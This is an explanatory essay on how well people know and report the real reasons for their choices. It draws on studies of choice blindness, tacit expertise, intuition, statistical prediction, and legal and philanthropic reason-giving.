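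That standard seems right, but this experiment is a weak test of it. The researchers compared average reports with average effects, and averages can't show whether some of the women knew what had influenced them. Each correlation was also calculated from only five factors, so a figure such as 0.14 is very imprecise.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And because the researchers questioned people shortly after a choice, they could not show that people would still be wrong if interrupted while choosing or trained to pay attention to their own thinking.

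### Is position something a shopper should have mentioned?

In 2014 the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection to the stocking study. Position may affect the choice only through the order in which people inspect the stockings. If so, a shopper who denies that position influenced her may be describing her own thinking correctly.

Suppose a shopper works from left to right, replacing her current favourite whenever the next pair seems at least as good. If all four pairs are identical, she will finish with the one on the right, or the one on the left if she works in the other direction, even though she thinks only about quality at each step. Nisbett and Wilson themselves raised a similar possibility, that shoppers may habitually hold off from choosing the first things they see.

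On this account, position, like shelf height for the shopper who bought jam, is a cause of her choice but not a motivating reason. "I chose it for its quality" would then truly state her motivating reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the study confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

The objection shows that the shoppers' answers are poor evidence that people don't know their motivating reasons, but it doesn't make those answers a good guide to what they would do next time. A shop owner who believed them would try to sell more of one pair by improving the knit, when moving it along the table would have worked. The shoppers are also wrong about the quality, since the pairs they chose were no better than the others, and they don't realise that the order of inspection may have made those pairs seem better.

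### Reasons for a face nobody chose

In 2005 the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) summarise the design in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then showed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but for three of the pairs used a card trick to show them the rejected photograph instead. Participants pointed out only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time.

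When Johansson and his colleagues swapped the photos, many participants explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. A man who had picked a dark-haired woman might say that he preferred blondes, which can't have been why he picked her. The researchers called the failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that the explanations people gave for swapped faces did not differ significantly in content from those they gave for faces they had chosen. The Swedish team suggested that people may be inventing their reasons in both cases. But the similarity is weak evidence for this, because someone may truthfully say that she chose one face for its smile and then, when she sees the other, find that it has a nice smile too.

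People also sometimes notice a swap without mentioning it. Taya and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 16.9 per cent of the swaps when they typed their reasons. Twelve participants reported at least one swap this way. When the researchers later asked whether there had been any problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps, bringing the total to 75 per cent of participants. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later reports may have been guesses.

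In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many people notice a swap and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen, and the computer showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials. In the second, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participants explained their choice, and an eye tracker recorded the size of their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs.

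| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified later | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

Participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when they said nothing about it. Nine of the ten people in the first experiment who never mentioned a swap explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who mentioned only some swaps said they had at first assumed they had pressed the wrong key. People who are face to face with an experimenter may also keep quiet because complaining comes close to accusing the experimenter of cheating.

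The photograph results are hard to explain as guesswork, because 90 per cent of the pairs that participants later picked out really had been swapped. The face results are less clear. Participants later identified only 53 per cent of the face swaps they had already pointed out aloud, so the memory test must also have missed many swaps they had noticed silently. They also wrongly picked out about 9 per cent of the unswapped pairs. If they remembered the swaps they noticed silently as well as those they mentioned, they had noticed about 47 per cent of the unreported swaps, since picking out 53 per cent of those and 9 per cent of the rest gives roughly the observed 29 per cent.

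This figure can serve as a rough guide to the 2005 experiment. If participants mentioned 13 per cent of the swaps and silently noticed 47 per cent of the rest, they noticed about 54 per cent and missed about 46 per cent. Choice blindness would be real but much less common than the original figure suggests. With the higher rate of later identification from the photograph experiment, they would have missed only about 15 per cent.

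Neither estimate is secure. Participants in the two 2025 experiments spoke up far more often than those in the original study, and a computer that shows the wrong picture is easier to doubt than a card in someone's hand. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that later reports depend on memory and on what participants infer once they know about the swaps. Their pupil data for swaps that participants neither mentioned nor identified later are limited, with only 16 usable trials from 11 people in the first experiment. Wider pupils may also reflect mental effort, which is how an earlier team interpreted a similar result.

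Sagana and colleagues found other evidence that people can accept a false record without adopting it as their own view. They asked 88 people to rate faces from 1 to 10 for how sympathetic they seemed, then showed them three of their ratings, each altered by three points. Participants objected to about 41 per cent of the alterations. Later, when told that some ratings had been false and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered figure only 3 per cent of the time. They recalled the exact original for 43 per cent of the alterations they had not objected to and 52 per cent of those they had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their recollections still drifted slightly towards the altered ratings. Some participants may have rated the faces again instead of remembering their ratings, which would show a stable opinion rather than a good memory.

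A participant who notices the swap but explains the wrong picture anyway, perhaps out of politeness, is giving a pretext rather than confabulating. Eight of the ten participants in the photograph experiment who said nothing about the swap said that they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence that people don't know their own reasons than they first appeared. They do show that people can readily give reasons for a choice they didn't make, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the speaker chose for those reasons.

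### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without tricks, by asking people how much weight they gave each feature of the options and comparing the answers with weights inferred from their choices. In a 1971 review of research on judgement, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported a recurring error, in which people overstated the weight they gave minor considerations and understated how far they relied on a few major ones.

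To infer weights from choices, a researcher has to assume how people combine the features. In the simplest model, the chooser adds up weighted scores, as the hiring manager did. But people often use shortcuts. Suppose a tenant gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. On scales from 0 to 1, Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.3 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen.

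| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the weighted scores | 0.415 | 0.405 | A |
| Consider only size | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Weight both features equally | 0.7 | 1.2 | B |
| Add up the weights of the features on which each home is better | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

Three of the four methods lead to the same choice here, so a researcher would need to see many choices to tell them apart. If he wrongly assumes that everyone adds up weighted scores, he may infer the wrong weights and, when they don't match the ones the tenant reports, blame the tenant's poor self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that this mistake affected studies of such choices in the 1970s and 1980s. In their own experiments, the weighted-sum model best described only 40 per cent of participants.

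Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Every participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of the studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and the third used real films. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each of three shortcuts. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices to find the attribute weights and method that best explained them, then compared these with what the person had said.

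| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Participants who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and could get a near-perfect correlation just by naming it. Without them, the averages in those studies were still 0.75 and 0.82. The film average was 0.52 without the smaller group who relied on a single attribute there. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. They clearly did better than random guessing, which would have picked the right method about one time in six, but most got at least part of it wrong.

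Morris and colleagues tested whether outsiders could do as well. They showed new participants every choice that one of the original participants had made and paid them for accurately identifying that person's weights and method. The observers' mean correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, and they named the right method less often. The choosers passed a harder version of Nisbett and Wilson's own test, because these observers had much more information than those in the crisis-centre experiment, who knew nothing about the individual woman whose ratings they were predicting.

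Morris and colleagues think it unlikely that the choosers' advantage came from memories of earlier choices or from private theories about their own tastes, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than other observers. They consider direct introspection plausible but do not claim to have proved it. A participant might also have decided early on to go for the biggest home and remembered that plan. She would then know how she had chosen without having observed her own mind making the choice.

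The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between stated and fitted weights. The scientists' mean forecast was 0.44, about half the true figure. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Their mean forecast for the share of participants who would name the right method, 36 per cent, was much more accurate.

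### Reasons, and influences that are not reasons

The shoppers failed to report an influence that they had never treated as relevant, whereas Morris's participants reported on attributes that the researchers had given them in a table to weigh. The researchers had also told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. The two results are compatible, because people can often say which of the considerations in front of them counted, and roughly how much, and still be unaware of influences they did not regard as reasons. Morris's team shuffled the order of the attributes, for example, but did not ask whether participants knew if that order had affected them. The team suggests that researchers could test this kind of awareness by adding subtle visual cues that change how people choose.

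Some of these influences are more serious than an item's place on a table. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help someone who seemed to be having a seizure when others could hear it too. The participants denied that the presence of other people had affected them, however the researchers asked. Some may have been ashamed to admit it, but many may have been sincere, because people who only heard about the experiments also predicted that other bystanders would make no difference.

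People can also notice an influence but get its direction wrong. Nisbett and Wilson showed each student one of two filmed interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and intolerant in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected their view of his accent, and said instead that his accent had made them like him less.

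A mistake like this could distort even the honest hiring manager's score sheet. Suppose she would have given A's experience a 5 from his application alone, but she liked him at interview and gave it an 8. With a 5, he would have lost to B. She has not changed her weights to favour him, she could describe them perfectly, and she really did act on experience. But neither her explanation nor the sheet would show that her liking for A had counted twice. To check, she could ask a colleague who had not met the candidates to score their experience from the written applications.

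## Why can good judgement be hard to put into words?

The hiring manager's liking for A distorted her scores without her noticing, but an influence that someone can't report may also be a skill. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side she is falling to, and the faster she is going, the gentler the curve she needs. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it would hardly help a beginner. Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit*, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

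Nisbett and Wilson's title, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reverses Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and both can be true of the same person. Many cyclists say that they turn left by turning the handlebars left, though they first have to steer slightly to the right. Their explanation is wrong, but they ride well. Mill made the same point about a colonial governor whom Lord Mansfield advised to give decisions without reasons, because the decisions would probably be right and the reasons wrong. But people who have decided badly and can't say why can use the same point as an excuse. To distinguish them from people with good judgement, we need evidence of skill that doesn't depend on the explanation.

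### Recognising what to do

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of fire crews, who have no time to list their options and compare them. The commanders usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected two, as Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). A commander recognised the type of fire from more than a decade of experience, and a plausible course of action came to mind. He imagined carrying it out. If it seemed to work, he gave the order. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he turned to the next most plausible one only if he couldn't fix the first.

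This procedure limits what a commander can truthfully say afterwards. If an inquiry asks why he sent his crew through the back door instead of the roof, he may have no answer, because he never considered the roof. Any comparison he offers would be one he made up later.

Klein's model builds on earlier chess research, which estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Herbert Simon, who worked on that research, concluded that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings the relevant information back from memory. A child recognises a dog in the same way, without being able to say how she tells it from a cat.

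Researchers can sometimes identify the cues. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborn babies could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed them in detail about particular babies and identified a range of cues from their answers. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. Tacit knowledge can therefore become explicit, but in this case it took outside researchers and long interviews, and a nurse who is worried about a baby has to raise the alarm without that help.

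### When to trust an intuition

Klein had spent much of his career showing how well intuition can work, while Daniel Kahneman had focused on how it fails. When they set out to map their disagreements, they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

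Firefighting and nursing largely meet both conditions. Buildings usually show warning signs before they collapse, and commanders soon find out whether they were right. Picking individual stocks does not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share was cheap, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. For example, good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets are favourable.

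In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers had found real expertise and others in which experienced people performed poorly. The first list included livestock judges, test pilots and accountants. The second included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks and not at others. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists, but only under conditions researchers can specify.

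Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

People cannot tell how reliable an intuition is by how sure they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how the candidate would perform. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel much the same, Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it.

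### The costs of demanding an argument

People who have to rely on someone else's judgement often want *legible reasoning*, which is reasoning set out so that another person can follow and check each step. Legible reasoning makes mistakes easier to find, but there is an argument against always insisting on it, which starts from the difference between searching through possibilities and evaluating them.

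AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched through possible sequences of moves, which anyone who knows the rules can follow. It also used a neural network, a program trained on examples, to estimate how promising each position was. These estimates depended on the combined effect of an enormous number of games, and it is extremely hard to explain how particular games affected any one of them. AlphaGo's developers could therefore show the sequences it searched, but not how the network arrived at the estimates that guided the search.

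Human experts are in a similar position. A Go master can recite the lines of play she considered but may be unable to explain why the position at the end of one of them looked good. If someone insists on an argument, she can give one, but it may be a rationalization. The counterfactual test helps to detect this. If a critic refutes her argument and she remains just as confident in the move, her conclusion probably didn't rest on that argument.

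Engineers could similarly have AlphaGo search for a few sequences in which the move its network favoured turned out well, and show only those. Spectators might be convinced, but they would have only a superficial idea of why the program favoured that move.

Pressing people hard for clear reasons encourages them to invent some. It can also make their choices worse. A chess master, for example, would be a much weaker player if she played only the moves she could best defend in words. People may also abandon good conclusions. Suppose an experienced teacher feels that a strict timetable would be bad for a certain student. Pressed for a reason, she cites a small study she once read about. When a colleague shows that the study is weak, she gives in, even though her view came almost entirely from teaching hundreds of students.

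### Strawberry jam

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested whether analysing one's reasons can make one's preferences worse. They asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about their choice of university subject. The ratings of students who had analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

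In a second experiment, 243 students chose among university courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. A likely explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and too little to the rest of their reaction.

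In the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks find several weaknesses in the jam experiment. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have forgotten or confused the tastes and fallen back on features that were easy to name. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their rankings were closer to the experts', but five students are too few to settle the matter. The students also lacked the experts' vocabulary for describing jam, so the result may not apply to people who have learned to describe what they are judging.

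Agreement with experts is also a questionable standard for taste. A student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike is not making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude after analysing reasons is not harmful in itself and might even be an improvement, so they looked at how people later felt about their choices. Students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks afterwards. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) used a still firmer standard, the results of basketball tournament games. Fans who analysed their reasons predicted the results less accurately.

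These follow-ups support the original idea, though they used different tasks rather than repeating the jam experiment. A bolder claim is that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted from thinking about them. In an early study of choices among four imaginary cars, 60 per cent of distracted participants picked the best one, against 25 per cent of those who had thought it over. Many later researchers could not reproduce this result. In a large experiment with almost 400 people, about 60 per cent chose the best option whether they had thought about it or not. These findings undermine the advice to leave hard decisions to the unconscious mind, but they don't refute Wilson and Schooler, because the people who thought about the cars did not have to write down their reasons.

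### Describing an intuition's track record

The teacher could have avoided her mistake by saying where her view came from. She might have told her colleague that she couldn't explain it, but that it drew on the hundreds of students she had taught and that similar feelings had usually proved right. This would have helped him decide how far to trust her view, even though he still couldn't have checked her reasoning.

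Numbers make such a statement much more useful. Suppose a nurse has cared for 1,000 newborns, of whom 50 developed a serious infection. She felt uneasy about 40 of the babies, and 25 of those 40 were infected. A baby who worries her therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of infection, compared with 5 per cent for all babies on the ward. A doctor should act on her unease even if she can't say what caused it. But she also missed 25 infections among the other 960 babies. A baby who doesn't worry her still has a 2.6 per cent chance of infection, so a doctor should not cancel a blood test just because the nurse is unconcerned.

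Such a record is only as reliable as the method used to keep it. People remember their successes better than their failures, so the nurse would have to write down her worries before the test results arrived. Someone would also have to check that she wasn't causing the outcomes she predicted, as the typhoid physician did while building up an excellent record.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

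A track record is hard to build when every choice is different, as when a donor compares vaccinating children with research on colonising space. Holden Karnofsky discussed this example in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. In *sequence thinking*, the donor combines everything in a single model, making her best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which option each one favours, and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count.

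In Karnofsky's example, a sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar and then reduces the estimates to allow for error. She cuts the vaccination charity's estimate by 50 per cent twice, which leaves a quarter of it. She cuts the space charity's estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent, which leaves 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one part in 8,000. Even after these cuts, the space charity has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, which is quite possible if it includes everyone who might one day live on other planets.

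A cluster thinker considers the same information but combines it differently.

| Perspective | Favours | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination saves lives cheaply | Vaccination | Fairly high |
| The space charity has the higher calculated value | Space research | Low |
| Quality of the organisation | Vaccination | Fair |
| Expert opinion | Vaccination | Fair |
| Record of similar charities | Vaccination | Fair |

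The calculation for the space charity counts in its favour, but it would count no more if the result were a thousand times larger. The cluster thinker supports vaccination.

Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking is better for choosing, mainly because a single bad estimate can ruin the result of a sequence. If a plan depends on ten things going right and each has a 70 per cent chance, the plan has about a 3 per cent chance of success. If one of those ten chances should have been 1 in 100,000, the 3 per cent figure is 70,000 times too high. He adds that successful forecasters tend to combine several models and to distrust any model whose results are far from those of the others.

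Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for discussion because it exposes the assumptions and lets other people challenge them one at a time. It is also better at producing ideas that conflict with conventional wisdom. Cluster thinkers often weigh considerations based on experiences that are hard to recall or share. Karnofsky has seen intelligent cluster thinkers give a single, rather unconvincing reason when asked to explain their views. He suspects that they were weighing many considerations and mentioned one of the heavier ones because they could not list them all. If so, they left out the others without meaning to hide them, and a listener who judged them by the reason they gave would underestimate them.

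The drawback is that a cluster thinker can dismiss almost any argument. Karnofsky sometimes tells people that he sees no problem with their reasoning but isn't giving it much weight. He suggests they respond by making the argument less uncertain or finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. This advice is useful if he adjusts his weights in response to evidence, but someone who had already made up his mind could say the same thing. Sequence thinking doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Karnofsky points out, many of its numbers are guesses, and people can often choose guesses that lead to the answer they want.

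### Grants that are hard to justify in writing

Karnofsky faced this problem at Open Philanthropy, a grant maker that grew out of GiveWell. In a 2016 essay, he explained that it was willing to fund projects with a more than 90 per cent chance of failure if success would do enough good. A grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has the same expected value as one certain to prevent 500.

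He did not expect to be able to justify every such grant fully in writing. He feared that staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid good grants whose merits were too complex to summarise. Open Philanthropy therefore tried to separate the two tasks. Staff recommended grants in internal documents, and after the decision makers had approved the basic ideas, other staff rewrote these documents for publication. The public version was meant to give the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process, and to suggest how readers could investigate further. For its criminal justice work, which relied on one specialist's years of conversations and reading, Open Philanthropy explained her role and why it had chosen her. Much like the teacher's better answer, this explanation described experience instead of giving a complete argument.

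But experience is weaker evidence of good judgement for a grant maker than for the nurse. If a skilled grant maker succeeds 10 per cent of the time, she has a 12 per cent chance of no successes in 20 grants. Someone half as good has a 36 per cent chance. Even 20 failures in a row would do little to distinguish them, and each result might take years to arrive.

Readers also can't easily tell whether the missing part of the case is expertise or something less respectable. Karnofsky acknowledged that some grants were difficult to separate from the friendships around them, and said that staff disclosed relevant connections to the decision makers. Since August 2017, however, Open Philanthropy has not written publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it works with. Outsiders therefore have less information for judging an argument that was already incomplete.

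### Simple formulas against experts

An expert's unexplained judgement is often no better than what she could write down, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave powerful evidence against that assumption. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

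Later reviews supported him. William Grove and colleagues compiled 136 comparisons in 2000, most of them from psychology and medicine.

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No clear difference | 65 | 48% |
| Expert more accurate | 8 | 6% |

In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of selection for jobs and university places. Employers who used a formula to combine information about candidates predicted job performance over 50 per cent better than those who used judgement.

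The formulas can be simple. In the 1970s Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed that a formula can do better than expert judges even if it just puts the relevant factors on a common scale and weights them equally. In one of his examples, how often a couple made love minus how often they argued predicted well whether they were happy. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which factors matter but bad at combining them.

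In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to use personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that approximated how they weighted the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

This happens because people are inconsistent. Suppose a clinician's implicit rule would correlate 0.5 with the truth if she applied it perfectly. She applies it unevenly, so her actual judgements correlate only 0.8 with the rule's. If her departures from the rule are random, her judgements correlate 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the truth. The formula removes the randomness, which restores the correlation to 0.5.

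These results are a problem for anyone who defends a choice by appealing to tacit knowledge. A formula can be checked completely because everything that determined the choice is written down. If the formula is also at least as accurate as the expert, then an expert who can't explain her judgement is asking others to give up the ability to check it, with no gain in accuracy.

The expert's best reply is that she may know something the formula leaves out. Meehl imagined a usually accurate formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find such exceptions far too often. A broken leg is also easy to put into words. If an expert can't name the special circumstance, she has less claim to overrule a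 formula that has worked in many similar cases.

Kahneman and Klein argue that the formulas' success does not discredit the nurse or the fire commander. Most of the studies involved weak and uncertain cues, which statistics can detect and a formula can apply consistently. Where cues are strong and feedback is quick, people usually learn them, though formulas also do better in very predictable settings, where people occasionally stop paying attention. A formula also needs a good list of factors, a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. A commander outside a burning warehouse has no such formula. Someone choosing between vaccines and space research has no formula either, but he also lacks the commander's training, so neither body of evidence gives much reason to trust his intuition.

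Intuitive judgement can sometimes be made at least partly explicit. The nurses' cues became part of a training programme once researchers had identified them. A cluster thinker could write down her perspectives, score each option on a fixed scale and add up the scores, much as Dawes recommended. This would limit the influence of any one perspective and let others see how she reached her decision.

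In hiring, the formula deserves more trust than the manager's intuition. Interviews provide weak cues, managers may wait months or years to learn how well a hire worked out, and they almost never learn how a rejected candidate would have done. The hiring manager might be right that there is something special about A, but she has had little chance to find out whether her feelings about candidates are usually right.

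## Why would someone withhold or replace their real reasons?

Unlike the nurse who couldn't say what had alarmed her about a baby, the hiring manager with the score sheet knows exactly why A beat B, yet she tells B only about A's experience. She may be trying to be tactful, since few people enjoy hearing that they made a poor impression. Or she may have promised confidentiality to a former employer who spoke frankly about a candidate. Governments often work under similar restrictions. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks (2019) says that giving public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuses of authority, and asks what happens when a government can't reveal its reasons.

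Someone may also withhold a reason because it would reveal their bargaining position. Suppose a couple would pay up to £320,000 for a flat because it is near a good school. They offer £290,000 and talk about the dated kitchen. They do dislike the kitchen, but they don't mention the school because the seller would then hold out for more.

None of these motives shows that the hidden reason is bad or that hiding it is permissible. A manager could send B the same letter to be tactful or to hide a prejudice.

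### Reasons as commitments

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer described a less obvious motive, avoiding commitment, in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*. A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports, so someone who gives a reason is committed to following it in later cases. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), Schauer gives the example of telling a friend that he donates to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend may then ask him to support another charity that does the same. He can still refuse, perhaps because he has run out of money, but he now has to explain why he is treating the two charities differently.

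Courts have more at stake, because lawyers and other judges rely on what they write. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives on the ground that it violated a right to privacy. Lawyers could use that reason in later cases on other subjects. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. A court that gives a broad reason limits its own freedom in future cases whose facts it can't foresee, so a judge may explain little out of caution.

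Courts sometimes fail to keep the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled that state courts could not enforce private agreements that kept members of some races from buying homes. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. The same reasoning would cover a shop owner who calls the police to remove black protesters for trespassing, but the Court avoided applying it to such cases. Schauer says that abandoning a reason like this suggests the court never took it very seriously. The judges may instead have meant what they wrote and only later realized how many cases it would cover.

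*Within the Sound of Silence*, a 2025 article in the *Cambridge Law Review*, argues that courts should sometimes limit the reasons they give in hard cases, so that they can settle a dispute without setting a harmful precedent. One of its examples is *Bush v. Gore*, which decided the 2000 presidential election. The majority wrote that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances". This kept the Court free in later election cases, but made it harder for critics to tell whether the judges were applying a principle or favouring a candidate.

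The hiring manager has the same incentive on a smaller scale. If she writes that A won on interview impression, the next rejected candidate who interviewed well can ask why the interview didn't count this time. Writing "A was the stronger candidate" makes that challenge harder because it commits her to almost nothing.

### Why a grant maker stopped explaining every grant

Organisations rarely publish their reasons for saying less, but Open Philanthropy did. Its staff had first wondered why large foundations wrote so little about their decisions, but in an early post they wrote that they no longer found this mysterious. Writing honestly about a grant usually means writing about the organisation that received it, and good organisations might stay away if working with a funder could damage their reputation. Staff therefore let grantees comment on drafts and withdraw information that was not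 already public. The comments sometimes led to months of negotiation. A charity could also drop out after seeing a draft, in which case the published page would say only that it had declined to participate.

The same post mentions another funder, who kept quiet because the reasoning behind the grants was not up to academic standards and would not seem credible. Decisions about grants always involve guesswork, and a funder who admits this can look worse than one who says nothing.

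Open Philanthropy concluded at the time that the benefits of explaining itself outweighed the costs, but its view later changed. *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced that staff had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and they still gave only a broad outline of the case. Few outsiders offered useful criticism, because they saw only part of the reasoning. Publishing plans for policy work could help opponents anticipate them, and in some areas staff risked harassment or widespread misunderstanding. In rare cases Open Philanthropy would delay publishing even the date, amount and recipient of a grant. It also began to avoid the word "transparency", because the word implied that the organization explained everything.

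Most of these motives concern the effects of publishing an explanation, not the merits of the grants. But the poor feedback that funders give as a reason for not publishing is partly a result of not publishing. When a funder publishes less of its reasoning, outside criticism becomes less useful, so the funder gains less by publishing.

The change also affects how much readers can infer from what they do see. In the earlier post, Open Philanthropy said that people trusted its work partly because they could pick any claim and check it. If one claim in ten were wrong, a reader who checked ten at random would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. Once staff choose which grants to explain, readers can no longer sample the others. Karnofsky said that staff would try to write about grants that were especially representative or interesting, but readers have to trust that they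 are representative.

### When nobody can check what the speaker says

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic answer to how much a listener can believe a speaker who he knows wants to influence him. It deals with what economists call *cheap talk*, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't verify.

Suppose the head of a department knows how much money a project needs, while the finance director knows only that it is between zero and £1 million, with every amount equally likely. The finance director wants to give the project exactly what it needs, but the department head wants it to get £100,000 more. For each of them, the loss is the square of the difference between the amount given and the amount they want, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

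The director can't simply believe whatever figure she gives. If he did, she would add £100,000 every time. If he responded by subtracting £100,000, she would add £200,000, and so on. But she can credibly tell him something less precise. Suppose she says only whether the project is "small" or "large", and let *c* be the dividing line, in millions of pounds. The director gives a small project the average of the amounts below the line, *c*/2, and a large one the average of those above it, (1 + *c*)/2. A head whose project needs exactly *c* wants *c* + 0.1. The line will hold only if she is indifferent between the two budgets, which means that the amount she wants must be halfway between them:

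*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 0.25 + *c*/2

This gives *c* = 0.3. The director gives £150,000 to a small project and £650,000 to a large one. A head whose project needs £290,000 wants £390,000. That is £240,000 more than the small budget and £260,000 less than the large one, so she truthfully says "small". If the project needs £310,000, the large budget is closer to what she wants, and she truthfully says "large".

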